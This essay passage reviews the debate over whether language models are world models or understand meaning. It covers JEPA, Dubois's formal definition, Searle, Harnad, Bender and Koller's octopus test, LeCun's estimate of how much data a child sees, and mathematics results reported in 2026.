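Predicting representations has some independent support. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links a JEPA's training error to the quality of the plans made with it. In the paper's tests, predicting representations held up better than predicting raw input when observations were unpredictable or the planning was difficult. The paper also finds that a representation made of too few numbers leaves out too much, while a longer one needs more data.

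The most direct reply is an opinion paper from June 2026. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that language models are themselves world models, only very restricted ones. A world model in this sense has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for what happens when an action is taken in a state, and a starting point. A language model with vocabulary V fits the definition like this:

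- S is the set of all finite sequences of tokens.
- A is V, since the only possible action is to choose a token.
- T(s, a) is the sequence s with the token a added to the end.
- The network supplies a probability for each action in each state.

This is correct but doesn't prove much, because the only "world" here is the text itself. A typewriter has the same kind of states, actions and rule. Only the probabilities are interesting, as Dubois acknowledges. LeCun could accept the definition and still ask for a rule T that predicts where a dropped cup will land.

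The experiments that Dubois cites are stronger evidence than the definition. Researchers trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it a board. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers with more than 99% accuracy. Others found the same with chess, and found that Llama 2 represents where places are and when events happened. Dubois concludes that tokens are the model's interface, and that the representation of the world is in the layers behind it. The experiments show that a model with discrete outputs can represent more than tokens. They are less relevant to video, because the moves determine an Othello position exactly, while earlier frames of a video don't determine details such as how leaves will move.

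Dubois also describes a range of designs between the two camps:

| What the model predicts | Can it train on ordinary text? |
|---|---|
| The next token | Yes |
| Several tokens at once | Yes |
| A summary of the text to come | Yes |
| Its own next internal state | Yes |
| The state of an environment after an action | No, it needs records of actions and their results |

The last step is the difficult one. Dubois puts the available data at around 10⁹ samples, compared with 10¹³ tokens of text, and nobody yet knows which kind of network would suit it best. He agrees with LeCun that current language models cannot plan in such a space, but expects researchers to reach that ability through gradual changes rather than starting again.

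One of his points against JEPA is weaker. He says its video versions return to discrete units because they cut each frame into patches. The patches have fixed positions, but their contents can be practically any list of numbers, so there is still no finite set to choose from.

LeCun's 2024 slides contain another argument, aimed at producing an answer one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, then:

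P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens only 0.005% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can repair one. But models that reason at length often correct earlier mistakes, and a program can reject a faulty answer and have the model generate another. The same calculation would apply to a model that produced continuous values one after another, so it isn't really an argument about vocabularies.

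### Learning from words alone

The most familiar argument concerns input and goes back to John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules for handling the characters. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols (syntax) is never enough to give them meaning (semantics).

Chalmers objects that this argument proves too much, because neurons also follow rules, the laws of physics, without regard to meaning, yet brains have meanings. He suggests the narrower principle that manipulating symbols does not by itself give meaning to those same symbols. This seems right about token numbers, but it leaves open whether the patterns a network builds from them can have meaning.

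Harnad's argument from 1990 is about the connection between words and things:

1. A definition in words helps only someone who already knows what some of the words stand for.
2. At some point, words therefore need a connection to things that doesn't go through other words.
3. A system with only text has no such connection.
4. Its words have meaning for the people who read them, but not for the system.

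Harnad said at the time that more text would not help, because all of Chinese literature would be no better than a Chinese dictionary. But his own example shows that once a few words are grounded, others can be learned from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra at first sight from the description "horse with stripes".

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the same reasoning to language models, in a thought experiment that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the octopus test. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and then cuts in and answers in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing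 useful to offer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. Training text contains only the expressions, so a model trained on it cannot learn the relation, however large the model is.

In *AI and the limits of language*, an essay from August 2022, Browning and LeCun argue that language is good at expressing discrete objects and the relations between them, but bad at expressing irregular shapes, complicated mechanisms or the movements needed to surf a wave. People understand each other because they share a great deal of knowledge that was never put into words, and a system trained on language doesn't get that knowledge. Browning and LeCun conclude that such a system can never come close to human intelligence, even if it is trained until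 "the heat death of the universe".

The usual reply is that the way words are used carries far more information than these arguments allow. Zimmerman and colleagues made this case for patterns of token co-occurrence. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* goes further and argues that models ground their words well enough to count as really understanding them. Even Browning and LeCun grant models some understanding, since most questions have far more wrong answers than right ones, and a model has to learn something about the subject to predict the right ones regularly.

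For example, researchers found a rough map of cities inside Llama 2, although nobody had shown the model where cities are. People mention neighbouring cities together and write about routes, borders and time differences, which was enough for the model to recover the layout. Someone who had read the same texts without ever seeing a map could do something similar.

The octopus also had much less text to learn from, since it overheard only two people, while a language model is trained on a vast number of descriptions of bears, sticks and emergencies. The octopus may fail because it never overheard anything about fighting bears, rather than because it cannot see above water. A second weakness is the premise that training provides only expressions. Developers also reward models for writing programs that pass their tests, and a program's behaviour is not part of its text, although it still happens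 inside a computer.

None of this refutes the definition. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, a good answer about bears doesn't show that the model has that intention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that critics often conflate several such claims under the phrase "lack of understanding", and avoids the word so as not to argue about terms. The disagreement is still deep. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) discusses a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly over whether a text-only model could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

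Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, concedes that nobody can honestly deny being surprised by what ChatGPT does. He attributes its performance to regularities in language that appear only at very large scale, but still holds that it lacks a direct connection between words and things. This is consistent with his 1990 view that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind. If symbols alone could do everything AI developers wanted, he saw no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine, though he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

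### How much a child sees

LeCun has tried to put numbers on what text leaves out. His 2024 slides compare the training text of a language model with what a child sees by the age of four:

text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has received about 58 times as much, which LeCun rounds to 50. At this rate, 300 hours of looking around would match all of the text. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish that text.

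The result depends heavily on the inputs. Another slide in the same lecture gives typical training data as 1 to 2 trillion tokens, a tenth to a fifth as much. Two bytes per token is also low, since Jain gives an average of about four. And 10 bytes (80 bits) per second is close to Zheng and Meister's upper limit for a nerve fibre. The estimate based on Koch and colleagues' measurements is about 9 times lower, and the one in *The restless brain* is about 80 times lower.

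| Assumptions | Child, in bytes | Text, in bytes | Child / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's main slide | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | 58 |
| The same, with 1 to 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 to 4 × 10¹² | 288 to 576 |
| Main slide, with 4 bytes per token | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹³ | 29 |
| 4 bytes per token, 9 million bits per second per eye | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹³ | 3 |
| 4 bytes per token, 1 million bits per second per eye | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹³ | 0.4 |

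Depending on the choice, the child has seen several hundred times as much data as the model or less than half as much.

A byte of vision and a byte of text also differ in how much information they carry. What a child sees at one moment is nearly the same as a moment earlier, and much of the rest is detail like the leaves, which LeCun himself wants a model to discard. Text is redundant too, at roughly 1 bit of information per English character, but people wrote most of it because they thought something was worth reporting. If we count only the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister find in behaviour, four years of waking life come to 72 megabytes. That is surely too low as a measure of what a child learns from, but it shows how little we can conclude from the raw count. Redundancy can also be useful, since a learner needs repetition to discover that objects fall.

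Children born blind are another problem for the estimate, because they receive none of these bytes and still learn to speak and reason about the world. This suggests that the kind of contact with the world matters more than the number of bytes. It doesn't show that text would be enough, since these children still have touch, hearing and movement, which LeCun's figure leaves out.

### Forecasts and results in late 2026

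Some of these critics also made claims about what language models could do, which are easier to check than claims about meaning. Browning and LeCun wrote in 2022 that a model could explain long division without being able to do it, and that its memory reached back about a paragraph. In 2024, LeCun said that language models are not good for "reasoning, planning, math" or for using tools such as calculators.

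Mathematics has changed the most since then. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that its model Claude wrote about the security of 123 software libraries. A program can check every step of these proofs. One of LeCun's 2024 slides shows a picture generated from a prompt about a mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with a robot's help. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was proved with AI in November 2026.

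| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can explain long division but not do it (2022) | Three leading models got every product of numbers with up to 20 digits right in Mohsenvand's tests |
| Remembers about a paragraph (2022) | The gpt-oss models take in 131,072 tokens, roughly half a million bytes |
| Not good for mathematics (2024) | 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, and machine-checked proofs |
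| Not good at using tools (2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided most errors in long additions when it could run code |
| Helpless in the physical world (2026) | None of these results tests it |

The specific claims about arithmetic, memory and mathematics were wrong, or at least stopped being true within a few years. The results also refute the strong form of the argument about inherited concepts. No text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to repeat. The systems used mathematical concepts that people had developed, as every mathematician does, but neither those concepts nor a vocabulary fixed before training confined them to what people had already found.

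Success in mathematics does little to weaken LeCun's argument about video. Mathematics is very different from a video of a tree in the wind, because its symbols are discrete, a correct proof contains no noise, and a machine can check it. LeCun and Manyika discuss the advantage of machine checking themselves, since a system that writes proofs or programs can use the checks to rate its own output. If LeCun is right about where token prediction works, we would expect it to succeed in mathematics. That success counts against his 2024 list, but not against his reasons for building a different kind of system.

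The results are also weaker evidence about text alone than they seem. Leading models take images as well as text, and developers train them on the outcomes of tests and often let them produce and compare many attempts. LeCun no longer counts systems with that kind of search as pure language models. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes his claim harder to refute because it excludes the most capable systems. The Othello model is cleaner evidence because it was trained only on moves, but it concerns a much smaller world.

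Knowing physics is also different from having physical skill. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got the right final answer on 49. LeCun's favourite examples of physical skill are a ten-year-old who clears the dinner table at the first attempt and a seventeen-year-old who learns to drive in about 20 hours. Harnad also wanted a test that included recognising and handling things, not only talking about them. Calculations don't measure the ability to do either. Even a robot that cleared the table perfectly wouldn't refute Browning and LeCun's conclusion, because it would need cameras and motors, and their claim was about systems trained on language alone.
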